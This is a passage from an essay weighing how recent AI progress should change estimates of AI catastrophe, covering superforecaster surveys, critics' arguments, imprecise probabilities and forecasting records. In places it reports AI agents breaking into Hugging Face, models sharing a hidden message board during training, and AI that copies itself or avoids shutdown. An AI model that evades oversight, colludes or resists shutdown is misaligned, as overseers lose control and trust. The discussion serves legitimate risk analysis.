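If disputes about AI risk were mainly about speed, people with low risk estimates should expect advanced AI later than people with high ones. Relevant data come from a project, funded by Carlsmith's employer, in which the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters for their probabilities for his six premises. They first answered alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform and revised their answers until May 2023. The table gives the medians of their final answers.

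| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) | Effect of the difference on the final product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building the systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | × 1.23 |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | × 1.13 |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | × 1.45 |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | × 0.38 |
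| 5. It disempowers more or less all of humanity | 40% | 5% | × 0.13 |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | × 0.42 |

Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for all six premises gives 0.2%, against Carlsmith's 5%. Timing explains none of this gap. The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that people would build these systems, and more pessimistic about making them safe, so the product of their first three medians was 42%, twice his 21%. Their final figure is lower because they were more doubtful than he was that flawed systems would do enormous damage and, above all, that the damage would grow until people permanently lost control.

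If the superforecasters adopted Carlsmith's figures for the first two premises and kept their own for the other four, the product of their probabilities would fall from 0.2% to 0.15%. If they kept their own figures for the first two and adopted his for the other four, it would rise to about 7%. Even if AI progress since 2023 had made them certain of the first two premises, that alone would raise the product only to 0.3%.

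Part of the gap comes from the sixth premise, which Carlsmith regards as largely a matter of ethics. He was not inclined to defer to forecasters on that. Without that premise, the products are 0.5% and 5.4%, which still differ about tenfold.

The overall level of these estimates is less reliable than their pattern. When the superforecasters directly estimated the probability of the whole argument, they gave 1%, five times what their separate answers imply. They gave a 6% chance that, if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, it would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly, because he found their written arguments unpersuasive and their forecasting skill unproven over such long periods. But he accepted that if high estimates would have made him more worried, low ones had to make him somewhat less worried.

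Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern among people on opposite sides of the debate. They had 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried experts read, forecast and argue with each other online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 88%. Yet the sceptics ended with a median estimate of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by that date, compared with 20% for the worried experts.

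The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Questions about progress in many AI capabilities turned out to be weak candidates. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

The worried experts and the sceptics did, however, disagree about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, giving medians of 2045 and 2450 respectively. They agreed about when AI would surpass people at most cognitive work, but not about how long it would take to far surpass them at everything. Some sceptics thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to do great harm, or that many uncommon tasks would still require humans. The low figure for Carlsmith's fifth premise may therefore partly reflect a forecast about capabilities, since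 a person can doubt that AI will disempower humanity by 2070 because they expect it to be too weak. Evidence that AI was rapidly advancing far past human level would then weaken their doubt in a way that another proof or coding record would not.

### AI as a normal technology

Some sceptics don't accept that AI will become so capable. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or even whether it is possible, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. Progress in AI counts directly against this position. It matters less to sceptics who accept that AI will be very powerful but deny that people will lose control of it.

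Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known examples. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean that AI will have small effects. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, summarizes their reasons. They argue that society will change slowly because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them all take different amounts of time. In their view, people will stay in charge, and controlling AI will become a growing part of their jobs. They also consider "superintelligence", as people usually describe it, incoherent.

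In a discussion with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said that safety planning should assume that every model can escape and copy itself. He preferred weak models to spread early, so that society could build defences before stronger ones arrived. He agreed that companies were heading towards leaving their decisions to AI, but expected this to take decades. Cotra replied that he was assuming defenders would keep up and clear warnings would come in time. Highly capable AIs with bad aims might work together against people, and then using some AIs to restrain others would fail.

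By September 2026, agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, and Kapoor and Narayanan had publicly revised their position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing a model. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they had underestimated how unevenly AI would improve, and so how quickly it could become good at hacking. Only the third mistake concerns capability; the first two concern how companies behave and would have been mistakes at any speed of progress.

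They still think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in, and that extra money would do more good spent on control than on alignment. They also think the incidents support their claim that danger will appear gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

The evidence for this last claim is mixed. People noticed before anything terrible happened, as they predicted. But according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and OpenAI discovered this only after the break-in. Incidents that come to light also tend to involve agents that hide badly, so they are weak evidence of how well a more capable agent could hide.

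Their view also depends on speed more than it first appears to. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a sudden break, such as AI rapidly improving itself. He thinks that even then no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But if people are safe because they will have time to adapt, evidence that they won't have time bears on whether they are safe.

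### Klainerman on proofs and extinction

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that many of AI's new proofs are correct, but not that they show an ability to invent new concepts. He illustrates the difference with two nineteenth-century results. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why, with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks solving famous problems doesn't show that AI could do what Galois did. Today's systems get better at meeting objectives that people give them, and he asks what objective could have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

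Klainerman makes a similar argument about self-improving AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the model it runs on. He says these systems work within a framework people designed, and that a self-sustaining process is a radically different achievement. He compares it to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another.

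This is mostly an argument about what AI will be unable to do, so further progress could refute it. The comparison with chemistry is weak, because slow progress in one field is little evidence about another, and METR has already estimated that AI is speeding up AI research. The argument also overestimates how capable AI must be to be dangerous. Carlsmith's premises are about systems that outperform people at tasks like hacking, persuasion or military strategy, none of which requires originality like Galois's.

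Klainerman says less about whether such systems would be safe. He calls reliable performance a practical engineering challenge and thinks it absurd to expect a machine to settle humanity's disagreements about values. But people who disagree about almost everything else could still agree that they don't want an AI to resist being switched off, which is closer to the subject of Carlsmith's third premise. Klainerman also accepts that failures of control matter even when nobody intends harm. His essay is a stronger reply to people who infer the danger from the proofs themselves, since a machine that proves theorems need not have ambitions of its own.

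### Trends and speculation

Klainerman and the superforecasters both distrust long theoretical arguments about things nobody has seen. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried experts in their study were more willing to rely on arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations. This preference for clear evidence, such as measured trends, is often called epistemic conservatism.

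For years, the burden of proof fell on people who thought powerful AI was near. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, argues that it no longer does. Cotra's 2020 model, which put transformative AI at around 2052, relied on a debatable comparison between computers and brains. Forecasters can now use METR's time horizons, which Schubert reports were doubling every three months, and the rapid growth in AI revenue. He concludes that anyone who expects these trends to break has to explain why.

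In reply, Yarrow Bouchard argued that extending a trend without knowing its cause is not empirical. The same method would predict that an accelerating car will eventually exceed the speed of light. Bouchard added that AI companies could earn a great deal from narrow products that never lead to general intelligence. Schubert himself notes that METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. These are good reasons not to assume that the trend must continue, but they don't justify returning to the old sceptical position, because the claim that progress will soon slow down now needs its own evidence.

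Schubert's argument about timelines bears on Carlsmith's first two premises but hardly on the others. A graph of time horizons shows the length of tasks AI can finish, not whether AI would seek power or whether people could stop it. Even the step from capability to economic change is contested. Schubert describes a survey in which economists assumed that AI would soon outperform top humans in research, coding and leadership, yet forecast annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050. He suspects that they didn't fully absorb the assumption.

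The trends do weaken one common reason for doubting the later premises. The sceptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues studied tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which made rapid extinction seem unlikely. If AI is changing quickly, people who rely on that assumption should reconsider their doubts, but the speed of change gives no reason to reconsider to those who doubt the danger because they expect control methods to work.

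Being cautious about what to believe also doesn't determine how cautiously to act. In 2001 Yudkowsky pointed out that someone making a conservative estimate of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineer designs the bridge for ten times the expected traffic. A person can therefore doubt the safety arguments and still want protection in case those arguments are right.

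A conservative case for or against the danger would need measurements of the danger itself. Narayanan asked Cotra's side for something like this, an observable real-world quantity that rises gradually as the threat grows. Without it, he said, the demand for costly precautions has the same structure as a warning that aliens might land tomorrow. Tests of whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown come closest, and both of Rosenberg's groups said such results would change their views. But the tests measure what a system can do under particular conditions. There are no past takeovers from which to extrapolate to the permanent loss of human control, and their absence is no evidence that control will last, because until recently no AI was capable enough to threaten it.

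## The view that no precise probability of AI catastrophe can be justified

People who debate how much AI progress should change a risk estimate assume that they have a well-founded estimate to start with. Some critics deny this. David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million, later doubted that estimating it makes "good methodological sense". If he is right, giving any figure was a mistake, and replacing his with 5% or 50% would not correct it.

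Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments relying on forecasts of AI risk, though they accept that people can sensibly give probabilities for unique events and don't mind researchers or companies making such forecasts for their own purposes. If a government restricts the open release of AI models, for example, the people it burdens deserve a reason, and a forecaster's 10% is a reason only if someone can explain where the number came from.

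### No past cases and no settled theory

Most risk estimates come from counting past cases. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call the reference class. Choosing the class always takes judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For AI catastrophe, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

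Counting the harm AI has already done doesn't help estimate the probability either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no equivalent theory for AI. Some forecasters have estimated when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan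 and Kapoor find that assumption far less reliable than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address loss of control.

A reader who replied to their essay added that AI risk has no baseline that leaves out human action. The asteroid estimate does leave it out, so it shows how much danger there is for people to remove. With AI, people create both the danger and the protection, and companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them. A probability of AI catastrophe is therefore partly a prediction of what companies and governments will do, including how they will respond to the prediction itself.

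The remaining method is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written explanations and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

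The objection is much stronger against some parts of a safety argument than others. Forecasters have years of measurements of what AI can do, which give them something like a reference class for Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build powerful planning systems. They have no reference class for his fifth premise, that power-seeking AI would go on to disempower all of humanity.

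### Whether anyone can show skill at judging rare disasters

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is weak support for an estimate the forecaster can't explain, because the usual scoring methods barely penalize exaggerating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. They calculate that under this rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster came out ahead.

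That number is so large partly because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out. For a forecaster who never gives a probability below *f*, the number of forecasts needed would fall from the order of 1/*f*<sup>4</sup> to about 11/*f*<sup>2</sup>, which is roughly 100,000 when *f* is 1%. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. It is therefore possible in principle to detect whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. But nobody has answered a thousand such questions about AI disasters, and skill at judging floods or bank failures might not carry over to them.

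Narayanan and Kapoor also think the logarithmic rule encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. They will score best on average by reporting about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure. However, 0.5% is also the right figure to use when deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile, so the rule distorts estimates less than it seems to.

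### How wording changes the answer

If people had precise credences, two ways of asking about the same thing should produce similar answers. The AI Impacts surveys test this by asking some researchers when machines will be able to do every *task* and others when machines will be able to do every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years between the two groups' forecasts in every wave.

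| Wave | Every task, 50% likely by | Every occupation, 50% likely by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

They don't know why. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name one of the last jobs machines would take over. Thinking about a particular surgeon or priest may make full automation seem more distant than thinking about "tasks" in general.

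Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought an achievement would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave its probability within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

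Even 34 years was shorter than the 37 years that both groups together had given in 2022. Grace and colleagues therefore had good evidence that forecasts had moved closer, although they could not say what the forecast was. But the direction of change is not always so clear. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for AI to be able to do all tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for all occupations moved 28 years later.

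### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of experts and superforecasters, about three scenarios for AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) for including no scenario in which progress nearly stopped. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and robots could make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard thought these options might lead respondents to see fast progress as normal.

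One of the report's authors replied that panellists had to choose the *best* match, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow". The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Bouchard answered that only a second version of the question, with different scenarios, could show whether the wording had influenced people. Bouchard is right, and having sophisticated respondents doesn't remove the need for that test.

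The institute also made a definite error. It had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast, where a candidate who is likely to win 55% of the vote may have a much higher than 55% chance of winning.

In an invented example, one panellist thinks rapid progress is 25% likely, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Another thinks it is 50% likely, and expects 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Both should expect an average of 35% of the panel to choose "rapid", so the question doesn't capture that the second panellist thinks rapid progress is twice as likely as the first does.

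The institute asked in this way because nobody can objectively settle which scenario came true, but it can count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward the people who predicted them. In December 2025 it corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The error affected one question out of 18, so it doesn't discredit the survey. But if professional forecasters can confuse a vote share with a probability, some of their respondents probably did too.

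### Percentages and very small numbers

Bouchard also cited a much larger effect from an earlier study by the same institute. When members of the public gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they had to complete the phrase "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

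Katja Grace responds in the AI Impacts FAQ that she knows of only one study that has found this effect, and that she sees no reason to assume the lower answer is more accurate. If thinking about other rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI should give lower figures than their colleagues, but their figures are similar or slightly higher. She also notes that the median answer was 5% or 10% for each of the survey's differently worded questions about extinction. This last point is weaker, because all the questions required a percentage as the answer, so comparing them cannot show whether asking for percentages affects people's estimates.

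Carlsmith uses the example of the potato president to give a related warning about tiny probabilities. Someone who puts AI risk at one in five million may mean only that it is very unlikely, in which case it would be unfair to hold them to the 1/*x* rule. Carlsmith still thinks rough estimates of AI risk are worth arguing about, unlike estimates in the potato example.

### Estimates that swing from day to day

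Carlsmith's own level of concern is also unstable. Some days he cannot see how things could go well, while on others he finds the story of AIs patiently gathering power and then rising up together suspiciously specific. He reports that other people who study the subject have similar swings.

If these changes were responses to evidence, people should rarely be able to predict them. By the 1/*x* rule, someone with a credence of 20% should think it at most two-thirds likely to rise to 30%. The same rule, applied to the chance of *no* catastrophe, makes a return from 30% to 20% at most seven-eighths likely. The probability of a full swing up and back is therefore at most 7/12, and that of ten in a row is at most about 0.5%. Someone who expects to swing like this all year is not treating each day's number as a considered judgement.

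Grace suggested to Carlsmith that credences shift because people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and knows of four considerations with likelihood ratios of 4, 2, 1/2 and 1/4. These cancel out, so the credence should stay at 10%. On a day when the person remembers only the two worrying considerations, the odds become 8 to 9 and the credence is 47%. On a day when they remember only the two reassuring ones, it is about 1%. Averaging the two days gives 24%, which is still wrong. A better remedy is to write down all four considerations and assess them together.

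Other people may also affect which considerations seem important. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median risk estimate of 70% among 89 people who had just attended a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People should change their minds when they hear a good argument, but an estimate made straight after an event about one side's book may reflect what they have just heard as much as it reflects all the evidence.

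By contrast, most forecasts changed little in the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey, where 74% of participants stayed within one point of their original forecast of AI's impact after nine months. However, they were forecasting the size of AI's effects, not the chance of catastrophe. The question was also worded the same way both times, so the survey could not show how much the answers depended on wording.

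### Ranges instead of single numbers

Instead of precise numbers, many philosophers use imprecise credence to describe partial belief, representing it by a set of probabilities instead of one. James Joyce, a prominent defender of the idea, argues that beliefs should be no more definite than the evidence for them. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who doesn't know how a bent coin is biased might both say that heads is 50% likely, but the second person has no more reason to choose 50% than 40% or 70%.

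The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imprecise probabilities compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise credence and revises it by Bayes' rule when evidence comes in. The person whose beliefs the committee represents holds a definite opinion only where all members agree.

Suppose an argument for AI catastrophe has three premises, and the evidence supports only a probability range of 0.2 to 0.8 for each, given the earlier ones. The first premise is that people will build very powerful AI. Then AI advances quickly, and the range for the first premise becomes 0.6 to 0.95, while the other two ranges stay the same.

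| | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest before the progress | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Highest before the progress | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| Lowest after the progress | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.024 |
| Highest after the progress | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.61 |

The risk was somewhere between 0.8% and 51%, and it is now somewhere between 2.4% and 61%. These ranges overlap too much to show on their own that the risk has gone up, but it has, because every committee member has become more confident of the first premise. A member who went from 0.2 to 0.6 has tripled their risk estimate, while one who went from 0.8 to 0.95 has raised theirs by about a fifth. The increase in risk could be less than one percentage point or more than 25.

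This conclusion depends on the other two premises staying the same. A member might raise the probability of the first premise from 0.8 to 0.95 but lower the second from 0.5 to 0.4, thinking that better AI would help researchers make AI safe. The product of the two would then fall from 0.40 to 0.38, and the committee would disagree about the direction of the change as well as its size.

LEAP's panellists mostly expect faster AI progress to increase the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert puts it at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists both explained that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt. Someone who trusts neither number could still take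 the fivefold difference as evidence that experts think faster progress raises the risk, though not as evidence that they are right.

Ranges also have problems. Choosing 0.2 over 0.15 as an endpoint is as hard to defend as choosing a single number. A range wide enough to include every probability between 0 and 1 prevents learning. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 will change each probability in the range, but the range will still run from almost 0 to almost 1.

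A person also cannot avoid Carlsmith's demand for consistency by giving a range. If the highest estimate on the committee is 1%, no member can assign more than a 10% chance to their own estimate ever reaching 10%. Someone who says the risk is "somewhere below 1%" and then jumps to 10% after an expected advance in AI has much the same problem as someone who said exactly 1%.

### Elga's sequence of bets

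The philosopher Adam Elga argues that imprecise credences allow people to make foolish choices. Suppose someone's credence that a rogue AI will cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2040 ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. They know that they are about to receive offers of two bets, one after the other:

- Bet A costs them $10 if the damage happens and pays them $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B pays them $15 if the damage happens and costs them $10 if it doesn't.

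Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5. But a committee member at 0.8 expects to lose $5 on bet A, and a member at 0.2 expects to lose $5 on bet B. If the person may refuse any bet that some member opposes, they may refuse both and give up the certain $5. A person with a precise credence who wants to maximise expected winnings would never refuse both, because they would refuse A only if their credence were above 0.6 and B only if it were below 0.4.

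One reply is that the person should treat the two bets as a single choice, and the whole committee would then accept both. Elga anticipates this reply and argues that someone who has refused bet A faces the same choice about bet B as someone who was never offered A, so it is hard to see why the earlier refusal should matter. Defenders can answer that people often have good reason to stick to a plan. The person could instead always use a single number from the range to make decisions, such as the midpoint. That avoids the loss, but the person then acts just like someone with a precise credence.

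A government could make a similar mistake by rejecting a safety programme because some estimates of the danger are too low to justify it, then refusing to relax an expensive regulation because other estimates are too high. Each decision looks cautious, but together they could leave the country worse off than a policy based on any one of the estimates. Elga's argument is therefore a good reason to consider related decisions together, but a weaker reason to think that the evidence supports a single probability.

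### White's painted coin

Roger White's objection is about learning. Suppose an AI researcher knows whether a model behaves differently when nobody is watching, and someone else has a credence of 0.2 to 0.8 that it does. The researcher writes the correct answer, "yes" or "no", on the heads side of a fair coin and the wrong answer on the tails side, then covers the coin's original markings. The researcher tosses the coin, and it lands showing "yes".

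Before seeing this, the other person was exactly 50% confident of heads. Now they know that the coin landed heads if, and only if, the true answer is yes. For a committee member with credence *c* that the answer is yes, Bayes' rule gives:

P(heads, given that the coin shows "yes") = ½*c* / (½*c* + ½(1 − *c*)) = *c*

The credence in heads has therefore spread from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.2 to 0.8. If the coin had shown "no", each member's credence would have become 1 − *c*, which also ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. The person knew before looking that, whatever they saw, they would become less certain about a fair coin. Philosophers call this dilation, and White thinks it shows that something is wrong with imprecise credences.

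Each member of the set satisfies the rule that today's credence must equal the average of tomorrow's possible credences, since the average of *c* and 1 − *c* is 0.5, even though dilation looks like a violation. Joyce and other defenders accept the spread as the right response. The person's uncertainty about the model now makes them uncertain about the coin, because their beliefs about the coin depend on a question about the model that they can't answer.

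This reply answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves a practical problem. Before looking, every member would accept a bet that pays $15 on heads and costs $10 on tails. After looking, a member who puts the probability of heads at 0.2 expects to lose $5 on it. A person who needs the whole committee's agreement would have a reason to avoid looking, even though looking is free.

### Acting without an agreed number

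People still have to decide what to do about AI, whatever they believe. Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that a decision to regulate a technology or to rush it already depends on guesses about its benefits and harms. If nobody states those guesses, policy will depend on the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. The reader who replied to them asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Part of their answer is that people who want to limit others' freedom must justify their estimates, while people who oppose the limits need not. This view of the burden of proof is a defensible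 political principle, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to settle a decision. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 2%. In the example with three premises, the committee's estimates at first ranged from 0.8% to 51%, so its members would have disagreed about the precaution. After the progress, the lowest estimate is 2.4%, which justifies the precaution to every member even though they still disagree about the risk. They would also still disagree about a much more burdensome precaution that is worth taking only if the risk is above 30%. They would then have to decide how cautious to be, and more careful estimates might not settle that.

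*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, similarly advises governments to use forecasts to construct scenarios instead of planning around one date. Language models drafted the report under human direction and review. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Governments could likewise prepare for several AI futures and decide in advance what would make them reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

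However, Sarma and colleagues tell planners to concentrate on scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", and judging plausibility requires a rough estimate of probability. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgement when they say governments needn't worry much about alien invasion. Scenario planning reduces the need for exact probabilities, but planners still have to decide which dangers are too unlikely to prepare for.

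### The case for rough numbers

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). Hickman argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because other people can check who is consistently accurate about AI progress. Forecasters can also use probabilities alongside scenarios and verbal predictions. The accountability argument works much better for capability forecasts than for estimates of extinction, which nobody will be able to score.

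Probability estimates can make a disagreement clearer even when nobody can score their accuracy. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself optimistic about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show that people interpret the same number in very different ways. But if Khan had only called herself an optimist, listeners might have assumed that she saw almost no danger.

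Giving a separate probability for each premise is even more useful. These estimates showed that Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about whether AI would permanently disempower humanity, which overall verdicts such as "worried" and "sceptical" would not have shown. The two sides' estimates for that premise are so far apart that the comparison is useful even if every figure is rough.

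Rough numbers do most harm when people repeat them without the reasoning or uncertainty behind them. Carlsmith published his 5% with low and high versions and a credence for each premise, but someone who hears only "5%" learns none of this. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and praise the 2022 tournament for doing so, but they think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply collect researchers' numbers. Grace replies that even uncertain guesses can correct a false belief, since her surveys disproved the common claim that nobody working in AI worries about extinction.

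Both sides accept numerical forecasts of AI milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that someone who has predicted past milestones well is more likely to predict the next ones well, provided the question measures something important. In 2024 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought this performance was little evidence of whether AI could replace workers.

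## Who forecast recent AI progress correctly

Fast progress can make people's warnings more credible only if those people forecast it better than others did. Since 2021, several groups have collected numerical forecasts about AI and compared them with the results.

### The first scored forecasts

In August 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts of AI scores on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind, competing for small cash prizes, expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The forecasters also underestimated scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, and both results fell outside the range they had thought 90% likely.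 Progress was slower than they expected on only one benchmark, which tests whether image-recognition systems can resist deliberate tampering.

The forecasters underestimated the pace of progress on MATH, though the timing of one announcement made their first miss look worse. They predicted a record of 12.7% for 30 June 2022, and Minerva, announced that day, scored 50.3%. Had it been announced a day later, the record on 30 June would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. The timing doesn't explain their forecast for mid-2023, which was 21% when the record was 69.6%.

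For the second year, Steinhardt entered his own forecasts. Both results fell well within his expected range, and the crowd on the public site Metaculus did slightly better than he did. He ranked AI experts third, superforecasters fourth and Hypermind's forecasters last. The order of the experts and superforecasters is doubtful, because both groups had forecast scores for 2024 and he had to judge their accuracy against Metaculus's forecasts at the time. In the tournament that supplied their forecasts, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended current trends, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

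Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his forecasts. He had listed ways systems might improve on MATH, and most of them occurred, though he had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data. The list's accuracy is better evidence of understanding than his two score forecasts, which could have been right by luck.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did much better in the next large test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly readers of the AI Digest newsletter and its social media posts. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did. In the table, annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

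| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

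The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. o3 raised the record from 2% to 24%, which made the question much easier for anyone who answered afterward. The survey made the revenue question harder by giving a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year. Even someone who had known this and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19 billion, which was too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

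People who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but were no more accurate. The later group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. Benchmark forecasts may also be a poor test of a timeline. Ege Erdil has expected full automation to take much longer than *AI 2027* does, mainly because he thinks benchmark scores are weaker evidence of how close it is, so he could agree with *AI 2027* about every score in the table.

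### Todd's comparison

Over the following year, forecasts again fell well behind AI progress. Benjamin Todd joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, in August 2025. In October 2026, he compared his forecasts and those of other groups with the results so far.

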